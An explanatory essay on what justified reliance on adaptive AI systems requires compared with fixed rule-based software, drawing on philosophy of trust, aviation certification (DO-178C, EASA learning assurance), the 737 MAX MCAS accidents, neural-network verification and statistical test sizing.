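# Trustworthiness requirements for adaptive AI systems and for fixed rule-based systems

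## What reliance requires, and the ways in which a system can change

Trustworthiness requirements for AI are the conditions that a computer system, and the people who build and run it, must meet before anyone has good reason to depend on it. They are easiest to state for a system whose behaviour is fixed, such as a lift controller or a payroll program. Engineers test it, and the results remain valid as long as nobody alters the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Many AI systems change during use, so they may later behave differently from how they did in testing. For example, a spam filter adjusts to the mail that its users flag, and a chatbot stores notes about a customer and uses them to answer later questions.

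Someone still has to decide whether to depend on the system, such as a hospital manager, a regulator, or a shop owner with a chat window on her website. That decision requires distinguishing between three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People rely on a system when they act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. A nurse relies on an infusion pump, for example, when she gives the dose on its display. The expectation can be weak. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) follows the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on a thing means acting on the supposition that it will do its job. Holton adds that a person can do this without believing that it will, because there is no better option.

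Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of why people use automated systems too much or too little, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve someone's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See deliberately leave behaviour out of the definition. In the psychological model they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but never switch it on, because there is no time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

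People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was "terrible at math" but still turned to it at two in the morning, when nobody else was available. Their trust depended on how competent they judged it to be, but they relied on it because it was convenient and let them make mistakes in private. Heavy use of a system is therefore poor evidence that it deserves to be relied on.

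Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that would justify relying on it. Trust can be high even when trustworthiness is absent. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

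Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does and has done), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent). When a system changes, some of these become outdated sooner than others. A record of performance applies to the version that produced it, and knowledge of the process becomes outdated when the algorithm changes. The designers' purpose may well stay the same through both changes. This fits a finding that Lee and See cite from research on personal relationships, that trust based on understanding the other party's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. But knowing a system's purpose gives a person little evidence about whether its latest update works.

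### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some philosophers think that "trustworthy AI" is a confusion. They start from a difference in how people react to failure. In Annette Baier's example, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues retell, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, just as a broken alarm clock does not betray its owner. Trust in the full sense leaves people open to betrayal, and on motive-based accounts this is because the person who trusts counts on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that only something with the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and that AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they have none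 of these. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" on these grounds.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI satisfies what he calls the rational account of trust, a calculation of how likely the other party is to perform, but in his view that account describes mere reliance. Calling AI trustworthy is therefore harmful, he argues, because it draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. The motive-based view need not exclude machines permanently. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but not trust it, yet she allows that they can trust agents, "natural or artificial".

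The reliability view does not appeal to motives. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives outputs adequate to the purpose most of the time. Nobody has to see how the algorithm works internally. The justification comes instead from "reliability indicators", which cover technical performance, sound scientific practice and acceptance by a competent community, and which must have guided how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm. Durán also describes reliability as a propensity to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that such reliability gives only defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons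 that later information can defeat. An unannounced change to the system looks like information of that kind.

A third view, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss in a note, ties trustworthiness to function. It holds that a trustworthy thing is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come both from what its designer intended and from what earlier things of its type did that explains why people still make them. A smoke alarm designed to ignore smouldering fires would work as its manufacturer intended but still fall short of what smoke alarms are for. The account explains this failing without attributing a mind to the alarm. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have commitments or obligations of the kind that would ground trustworthiness.

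The main disagreement is over whether trustworthiness requires someone who could let others down, but a person can decide whether to depend on a system without resolving it. All sides accept that people rely on machines and that some of this reliance is better grounded than the rest. Ryan's worry is still relevant to the decision, because people approve and announce an adaptive system's updates, or fail to, and no theory denies that those people can be trustworthy.

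Trusting people differs from relying on machines in a way that matters a good deal for systems that change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust them. Some writers apply this idea to machines. Zanotti and colleagues describe an account of medical AI in which a physician at first relies on a system while updating beliefs about its performance, and comes to trust it when they stop updating those beliefs. That may be a sensible way to save effort with a fixed system in stable conditions, but an adaptive system continues to change after the physician has stopped checking it.

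### Five kinds of system

"Adaptive" covers several quite different arrangements, and what a cautious user should ask depends on which of them is in play.

The oldest kind of system runs on hand-written rules. For a tax calculator, people wrote down what it should do in each case. Its behaviour changes when someone edits those rules, and a reviewer can read them.

A frozen model comes from training. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer alter. Think of an image classifier that a manufacturer installs in an X-ray machine and leaves alone. Nobody wrote a rule for each response, so reading it will not reveal much, but it is as fixed as the tax calculator. (The US Federal Aviation Administration calls this "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI.)

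Many services periodically replace their model with a retrained version. A bank might train a new fraud detector every month on recent transactions. Each version is frozen and can be tested before release, but the service that customers see changes with each replacement, even though its name stays the same.

A system's behaviour can also change while its model is frozen, through stored memory, retrieved material or instructions. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI interface when the doorbell rings. The model that proposes the next step is one component among many. Another fetches the official guidance on acceptable photographs, a memory records how far she had got before answering the door, and tools give access to her phone's camera. New guidance or a different memory can lead to a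 different next step even if the model's parameters stay the same. Alglave would limit such systems by fixing in advance what information they can access, which tools they can call and when they must stop. She thinks even this is hard at present, because language models can ignore their instructions.

Finally, a model may change its own parameters while in use, as a recommender does when it adjusts its weights after every click. Each interaction creates a new version, so there is no release date at which anyone could have tested it.

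How dangerous a system is depends on more than which of the five kinds it belongs to. A recommender that learns in use but only reorders holiday photographs may deserve less worry than a frozen model with access to a bank account. The memory-and-retrieval kind is probably the easiest to misjudge, because its version number can stay the same for a year while its behaviour changes. Real products also mix the kinds.

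### Fixed, deterministic and predictable

Being fixed, being deterministic and being predictable are separate properties of a system. A system is fixed if the parts that determine its behaviour do not change after release. It is deterministic if the same input, with the same internal state, always gives the same output. It is predictable to a particular observer if that observer can say beforehand what it will do, closely enough for their purpose. People often call a rule-based system "deterministic" when they mean that it is fixed, and "predictable" when they mean that it is either fixed or deterministic.

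A fixed system can give random outputs. For example, a frozen language model might answer a certain question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Two people who ask that question a minute apart may get opposite answers, though the model has not changed. But the probabilities are fixed, so a tester can check them. If the question is asked 1,000 times, about 700 answers will be "yes", and in roughly 95 out of 100 such runs the count will fall between 670 and 730. Whether the variation is tolerable depends on the task. One defence practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) accepted variation in the wording of an answer as long as the facts were right.

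A deterministic system can surprise its users. Suppose an online shop takes 10 per cent off any basket over £54, then charges £5 for delivery if the total is below £50. A customer with £54 of goods pays £54. If she adds a £1 pen, the discount reduces her total from £55 to £49.50, so she loses free delivery and pays £54.50. Each rule is reasonable and no chance is involved, yet hardly anyone would expect the result. Systems with thousands of interacting constraints are much harder to predict. A developer of crew-planning software told Bosch and colleagues that some 10,000 airline crew look at the plans and wonder why they did not get a particular assignment. His company was using optimisation algorithms long before generative AI.

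An adaptive system can also be deterministic. A thermostat that sets tomorrow's start time to the average time the household got up over the past week is both, and its owners can predict it quite well. So knowing that a system is deterministic is not enough to tell whether it will behave next month as it does today.

### Three conditions for justified reliance

Someone who wants to rely on a system to behave as intended needs three things:

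1. a statement of the intended behaviour, including what the system must never do;
2. evidence that the present version meets the statement;
3. a reason to think that the evidence will still hold after the next change.

Practitioners in very different industries have much the same idea of intended behaviour. Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior people in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking in March and April 2026. The interviewees agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. A defence architect illustrated the last condition with software that performs its task perfectly but also contacts "some secret server somewhere".

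The statement has to come before the evidence because it determines what the evidence must show. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that the available techniques for demonstrating trustworthiness, from mathematical proof to testing and monitoring during operation, all need a specification. Durán discusses a case in which the wrong specification led to a seriously mistaken conclusion. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which is about chance, so the first result was not just a flexible network memorising its data. Durán objects that none of this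 justifies believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. The evidence supported the claim that the network could reproduce these labels on similar photographs, but not a claim about criminality.

Evidence is also limited in scope. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there, and trustworthy without qualification when it does so in every scenario within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. They admit that many data-driven systems come with little specification. They also expect a system's trustworthiness to vary over its life, as it is repaired and modified and as its sensors and hardware age. People who rely on even a fixed system therefore need some reason to think that old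 evidence still holds. Often the reason is simply that nobody has modified the system and its surroundings have not changed.

That short reason is not available for an adaptive system. An engineering consultant told Bosch and colleagues about an autonomous underwater vehicle whose engineers extended its autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. The earlier tests were presumably sound, but they were done on a vehicle with less autonomy.

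### A customer-service assistant

A hypothetical but ordinary product shows how many changes a person would have to track. An online shop, the operator, runs an assistant that handles returns. A small program applies two refund rules: customers may return an unwanted item within 30 days and a faulty one within a year. An outside provider hosts a language model, which reads the customer's message and labels the return "unwanted" or "faulty". After each conversation, the assistant stores a few notes about the customer and gives them to the model the next time that customer writes. The parts below roughly follow Alglave's list of an agent's components, with the agent's surroundings added.

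| Part | Who can change it | Does the operator hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | The operator's policy staff and programmers | Yes, since it makes the change |
| Program that applies the rules and connects the parts | The operator's programmers; suppliers of the software it builds on | Yes for its own edits; for suppliers' updates, if someone reads the release notes |
| Written instructions to the model | The operator's staff | Yes, though perhaps not the team that ran the tests |
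| The model's parameters | The provider, by putting a new version behind the same name | Only if the contract or the provider's practice includes notice |
| Filters, hidden instructions and randomness settings around the model | The provider; the operator for any settings open to it | For the provider's changes, only if the provider announces them |
| Help pages and product descriptions that the assistant retrieves | Web editors, product teams, manufacturers | As an edit to a web page, rarely as a change to the assistant |
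| User memory | The assistant, after each conversation; customers, through what they write | No, unless the operator logs and reviews the notes |
| Text of the current conversation | The customer | Only afterwards, from logs |
| Order records and payment tools | The operator's IT staff, couriers, payment firms | Usually for planned changes; not for wrong data |
| Surroundings: products, customers' habits, consumer law | Manufacturers, customers, legislators | For the law, yes; otherwise through complaints and odd figures |

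The refund rules are the one part that everybody would call fixed, but they determine only whether a given label leads to a refund, and the label itself can change. Suppose a customer writes, 45 days after delivery, "The kettle has stopped doing the job for me." The present model labels this "unwanted", and the program correctly refuses a refund. The provider then releases a new version that labels the same sentence "faulty", and the program correctly pays, although no one has edited a rule. Memory can also change the label, even without a new version. If the stored notes say that this customer once reported trouble with the kettle's switch, the model may label her message "faulty" and identical words sent by a stranger the same afternoon "unwanted".

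The operator could meet the first condition by writing down what counts as faulty and what the assistant must never do, such as promising a refund that the program has not approved. It could meet the second by running a few hundred past messages through the assistant and checking every label. Those results would provide little evidence about how the provider's next model will behave. Testers could also easily leave the memory empty, in which case the results would provide little evidence about how the present model handles a customer with two years of notes on file.

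## Stating the intended behaviour

An online shop can describe what its returns assistant should do in a page or two, but aircraft manufacturers need a much fuller statement because regulators expect them to trace each part of their software to a requirement. Their main standard for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it.

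### From a requirement to a line of code

Engineers start from what the aircraft must do and break it down until the programmer has almost nothing left to decide. A simplified warning against landing with the wheels up might go through four levels:

1. Aircraft: the crew get a warning if they are about to land with the wheels up.
2. System: a horn sounds whenever the aircraft is below 800 feet with its flaps set for landing and any wheel not locked down.
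3. Software, high level: the program reads the height, flap and wheel signals ten times a second, and treats a missing wheel signal as "not locked".
4. Software, low level: if height is less than 800, the flap setting is 30 or more and the wheels-locked signal is false, set the horn output to 1.

The code is then little more than a translation of the last line. Engineers record the links between levels in both directions, a practice called traceability. A reviewer can follow the links down to confirm that every requirement was implemented, and up to confirm that every piece of code is there to meet a requirement. The upward check could catch software that also contacts a secret server. A few requirements, such as the choice of ten readings a second, appear only during design and have no parent. The engineers must report these to the people who assess the aircraft's safety.

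Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements, and they measure how much of the code the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. These checks are stricter when a failure could do more harm. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five design assurance levels, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision (here height, flaps and wheels) can change the outcome by itself.

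### Where the links break

Engineers who train a neural network to find the runway in a camera image can write the aircraft and system requirements as before. But no low-level requirement specifies that a certain weight shall be 0.23, and nobody could name the higher-level requirement that this weight serves. The FAA concludes that the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the trained network or show that such requirements cover those at the level above. In effect, the network is its own lowest-level requirement. Programmers can still trace the code that multiplies the weights back to the definition of the network, but they cannot trace that definition to a higher-level requirement.

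Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Reviewers also cannot read through the weights to find behaviour that nobody asked for.

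US rules for aircraft equipment require that a system perform its intended function and that its designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA expects those rules to be adequate for frozen models. The requirements at the top of the chain therefore still apply, but engineers can no longer show by reading that the bottom of the chain follows from them.

In some tasks, even the top-level requirement is vague. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly without cutting in. The rule gives no distance in metres, and learner drivers pick up its meaning from examples. For other tasks, such as reading X-rays, the only requirement may be that the system agree with what an expert would say.

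Adaptive systems raise a separate problem of timing. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that conventional methods assume requirements are fixed and that engineers can state them completely and precisely before operation begins. The standards they examine proceed from requirements to design, implementation, testing and finally deployment. When a drone learns new manoeuvres in gusty wind, its design is, in a sense, still changing after deployment. The researchers call for standards under which certification continues while the system runs.

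The right behaviour for a system can change, as can the system itself. One example from the literature is a powered mobility device for a child with disabilities. As the child's skills develop, the device should give different help, so an unchanged device may give the right amount of help in March and too much by December. A designer could sensibly write a requirement that stays constant, such as "give the least help that prevents collisions", but the tester would then have to know how much help the child needs at the time of the test.

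### What engineers can write instead

Without a full set of links, engineers can still write several other kinds of requirement, and most systems will need more than one.

Engineers can declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the trained part. For the runway camera, the operational domain might be "daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres". The operational design domain would add detail, perhaps the angle of the sun and the amount of dirt on the lens. Some ranges depend on others. For example, the distance at which the camera must find the runway shrinks in haze. Engineers then use the domain to decide which data to collect for training and what to monitor in flight.

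A domain constrains a system's inputs but does not specify the correct outputs, so two versions of an adaptive system could share a domain and give different outputs for every input in it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA counts a model's outputs as intended behaviour when the input lies inside the domain and as unintended when it lies outside. By that definition, a camera that misses the runway on a clear day is showing intended behaviour, even though it has made an error.

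Requirements on training data come closer to specifying the answers. EASA wants the data to be correct, complete and representative of the domain. This matters because a model can learn something irrelevant that happens to accompany the right answer. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that achieved high accuracy this way. A data requirement could reduce that risk, for example by forbidding engineers to take all the images of sick patients from one hospital. Such a requirement also needs an agreed standard for correct labels, which does not exist for emotions. When a system learns in use, much of its data comes from people who have never seen the requirement, so engineers have to turn the requirement into a filter on what the system may learn from.

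Limits stay valid for longer if they do not depend on how the system works. For example, "Never promise a refund that the program has not approved" still applies after any update to the assistant. But a system can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated car in a market square where many people are crossing the road. The safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, which might take hours.

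Prohibitions therefore need to be paired with a minimum level of performance. EASA asks applicants to choose measures of performance, test the model on independent data and quantify how well the results will carry over to new cases. For a frozen model, Hoeffding's inequality provides such a figure. If engineers test the model on *n* independent cases drawn from its conditions of use, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.04, this bound is about 0.04, so a model that fails 2 per cent of the tests very probably fails less than 6 per cent of the time in use. The guarantee covers only the version tested. If a system changes its parameters after every interaction, its current version has usually not been tested on any cases, so *n* is zero.

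Engineers can also write requirements for the way in which the system learns. EASA has built most of its approach around these.

### EASA's learning assurance

Conventional "development assurance" bases confidence in software on how rigorously people wrote it. EASA extends this with learning assurance, which uses planned and systematic actions to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained part must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle cases that were not in its training data and withstand disturbances.

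This adds a stage to the engineers' work. They traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, and calls the result a W. Engineers set requirements for the trained part, collect and check the data, train the model and test it. They then move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the move has not degraded it. They also document every step, so that an investigator can find out which data and training run produced a given version.

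Learning assurance, as Issue 02 describes it, applies only to models that are frozen at the time of approval, so it does not cover learning in use. EASA's later proposal for detailed rules also keeps adaptive learning out of safety-related systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Issue 02 restricts even frozen models. EASA will at first accept none at levels A or B, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them.

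A joint European and American committee is writing ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation whose first version will cover only levels C and D. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft emphasises model development at the expense of evaluating the deployed model. The FAA would prefer requirements on the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

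Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built and gained approval for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. As evidence, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. It was probably also unusually easy to specify, because engineers already had an algorithm for the task and could compare the network's answers with its output.

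For a frozen model, the FAA's preference seems right, because a careful process can still produce a bad model and testing the model itself can reveal that. For a system that learns in use, the FAA says that nobody can qualify each version, so assurance has to address the learning. Such requirements might specify which data the system may learn from, how far it may move from the approved version, and when it must return to that version.

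### Written rules and knowledge bases

Rules can also produce behaviour that nobody wrote down. Issue 02 does not target rule-based algorithms that are already certified. In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to symbolic AI and other techniques (EASA, 2026). Symbolic systems reason over explicit statements of fact and logic. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposal's opening chapters, EASA separates these systems from traditional programs, in which people wrote every rule into the code and can trace each one.

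A traditional program for checking prescriptions might contain the rule "warn if a patient taking simvastatin is prescribed clarithromycin". A knowledge base might instead record that clarithromycin, an antibiotic, blocks a certain liver enzyme, and that this enzyme breaks down simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A reasoning engine combines the two facts and derives that simvastatin will build up in the patient's body, so nobody has to write the warning. If the knowledge base lists 40 drugs that the enzyme breaks down, an editor who adds one more blocker creates 40 new warnings.

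Reviewers can read each fact in the knowledge base and follow each inference, which they can't do with a neural network. But besides checking the code, they have to check the knowledge base for errors and gaps, and recheck it after every edit.

### When the rules are wrong

Traceability can show that code follows from its requirements, but not that the requirements are right, and they are rarely complete. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a specification for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A tool that builds controllers automatically from specifications reported that no such robot was possible, because the specification did not rule out walls moving and hitting the robot. The engineers had to add the assumption that walls do not move. People make such assumptions without noticing, which causes problems when one of them is false.

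The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. Its larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to compensate. The rule was roughly that MCAS would move the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air gave a high reading. If the pilots countered the movement with their trim switches, MCAS would wait five seconds and repeat it if the reading was still high.

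On 29 October 2018, the sensor supplying the MCAS software on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS acted on a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died in the crash.

The software did what its designers had specified, so tracing every line of code to a requirement would not have prevented the crash. In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators criticised the software's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond. Boeing had considered an unwanted activation, but expected pilots to recognise and correct it quickly. It had not properly allowed for a crew facing repeated activations while the same faulty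 sensor set off other warnings.

The accidents are good evidence against treating a system as safe because people wrote its rules, though they are no evidence that a trained controller would have done better. Investigators could state what was wrong with MCAS in a few sentences, and Boeing could write the remedy as new rules: compare two sensors, act only once for each high reading, and never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. An adaptive system also needs limits like the last one.

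### A medication alert written twice

For example, a hospital's prescribing software might warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Warfarin thins the blood, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take it. The fixed version of the alert interrupts the doctor every time the two are prescribed together. The adaptive version covers many combinations and learns from the alerts that doctors dismiss, so it can show less useful ones in the margin without interrupting. All the figures below are invented.

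| Version | Requirement | Can the hospital check it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Interrupt when a doctor prescribes any painkiller on the list to a patient with a current warfarin prescription | Yes, by trying every drug on the list |
| Fixed | If the patient's record is unavailable, say that no check took place | Yes, by disconnecting the record |
| Fixed | The list contains every relevant painkiller | Only as of the day when pharmacists review it |
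| Adaptive | Always interrupt for warfarin with a listed painkiller, whatever doctors have dismissed | Yes, if a separate fixed program makes this decision; otherwise only for the first version |
| Adaptive | Interrupt for at least 490 of 500 past prescriptions that pharmacists marked as dangerous | Yes, for the first version |
| Adaptive | Every later version meets the same standard on recent prescriptions | No; the hospital can check only that the procedure for measuring it works |
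| Adaptive | Learn only from dismissals that a pharmacist has approved | Yes for the filter, no for the quality of future approvals |
| Adaptive | Reduce the share of interrupting alerts for any combination by at most 10 percentage points a month | Yes, by feeding in simulated dismissals |
| Adaptive | Use the fixed rules on wards that supplied no training data | Yes, by simulating a prescription from each such ward |
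| Adaptive | Do not increase the number of patients harmed by missed interactions | No; only use can show this |

The fixed alert passes nearly every check but can still fail a patient. If she buys ibuprofen at a supermarket, her record will not include it, and the software will correctly show no alert. A doctor interrupted forty times a day may also dismiss the one alert that matters. The second problem is a fair argument for the adaptive version, since a rule that interrupts every time meets its specification even when nobody reads the alert any more.

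Most of what the hospital can check in the adaptive version is the set of controls around the learning, namely the filter, the speed limit and the fixed program for warfarin. The requirements for these controls need as much care as any others. For example, the limit of 10 percentage points a month would allow the share of interrupting alerts for a dangerous combination to fall from 95 per cent to 35 per cent in six months. The hospital would need to add a minimum share for each combination, and its pharmacists would have to set that minimum before the system started learning.

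## Testing one version, and what a change does to the result

Once the hospital's pharmacists have set a minimum share of interrupting alerts, someone has to check whether the software meets it. For a fixed version, engineers can try every possible input, prove mathematically that the requirement holds, or run a sample of cases and reason from the results. Each method gives a result for that version only, so a change to the software affects all three.

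### Trying every case, and proving the rest

The refund program in the returns assistant takes two inputs, a label and the number of days since delivery. With two labels and delivery dates up to 999 days ago, there are 2,000 possible inputs. A programmer can run them all in a second and compare the answers with a table from the policy staff. If all the answers match, any remaining error would be in the table.

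Few programs are small enough to test exhaustively. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* mentions exhaustive testing only in a footnote, as a very rare exception. For the warning against landing with the wheels up, heights up to 50,000 feet, ten flap settings and three states of the wheel signal make about 1.5 million combinations, which seems manageable. But if the horn should sound only after ten low readings in a row, to avoid false alarms, the tester must try sequences of ten readings, about 6 × 10^61 in all.

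A proof can cover many cases without anyone having to run them. In the refund program, both time limits are a year or less, so no branch can pay a refund after 400 days, or after 40,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expected that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they thought that no such problems existed yet. There are now some, including seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009, a team in Australia had proved that about 8,700 lines of its code matched their specification.

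Littlewood and Strigini also saw two weaknesses in proofs. One is that people and proof tools make mistakes, which better techniques can reduce. The other, which is harder to remove, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong, as Boeing's specification for MCAS was.

### Proof for frozen neural networks

Engineers can also prove things about a trained network, though usually much less. They choose a range of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that range. A tool then calculates limits on what each part of the network can produce.

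A network with two neurons and an input *x* between 0 and 1 shows the method. Neuron A outputs *x*, neuron B outputs the larger of *x* − 0.5 and zero, and the network outputs A − B. The property to prove is that the output is never negative. A lies between 0 and 1 and B between 0 and 0.5, so the tool can prove only that A − B lies between −0.5 and 1. Because that range includes negative values, the tool splits the range of *x* in two. When *x* is at most 0.5, B is zero and the output is at least 0. When *x* is at least 0.5, A is at least 0.5 and B is at most 0.5, so the output is again at least 0, which completes the proof. A large network may need very many splits, since each new one can double the number of pieces.

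*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results of an annual competition for such tools. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone can prove about it. For nine control tasks, the organisers asked for proofs over every state within the system's limits, and those networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. For the largest network, an image classifier, some questions concerned changes to a single pixel of one picture.

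Most questions about image classifiers are of this local kind. The tool takes one picture from a test set and tries to prove that the network still gives the right label if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the winning tool proved that 66 per cent would keep their correct label under changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Researchers had trained these networks to resist such changes. Even so, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 such questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it left one in seven unanswered.

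The tools contain errors too. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-place tool. Ladner and colleagues still call verifying neural networks an open problem.

Language models are largely beyond these methods. The competition's closest task used networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers, so it would not cover a mistake by the language model.

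These proofs are useful where part of the intended behaviour can be specified exactly. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, with requirements such as "for inputs in these ranges, the estimate must lie between these values". No one has an equally exact description of what a runway looks like, so the proofs are less useful for networks that detect runways.

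A proof about a network holds for one set of weights. After retraining, the engineers have to run the tool again, and the new network may fail the check or the check may take too long. A bank that retrains its fraud detector every month could probably do that. Repeating the check would make little sense for a recommender that adjusts its weights after every click, because checking a single property can take a quarter of an hour.

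### How long a test has to be

Statistical testing does not depend on how a system works inside, so it suits rule-based programs and neural networks equally. The tester runs the system on cases drawn from its conditions of use and counts the failures.

Suppose that the system fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. It passes one case with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that number is 0.05 or less, a system with failure rate *p* would get through the whole test at most one time in twenty. A tester who sees no failures can then exclude that rate at 95 per cent confidence. For any confidence *C*, the condition is

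(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, or *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

To exclude a failure rate of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the tester divides ln(0.05) by ln(0.999). The answer is just over 2,994, so the test needs 2,995 clean cases. When the failure rate *p* is small, 3/*p* is a good approximation of the number needed. The last column of the table assumes that the returns assistant handles 500 conversations a day.

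| Failure rate to exclude | Clean cases needed at 95 per cent confidence | Time at 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 days |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 16,400 years |

When a test finds no failures, the formula above gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent with the formula and nearly 4 per cent with Hoeffding's inequality. A tester who sees one failure needs a longer test, of about 4,740 cases, to exclude a rate of 0.1 per cent.

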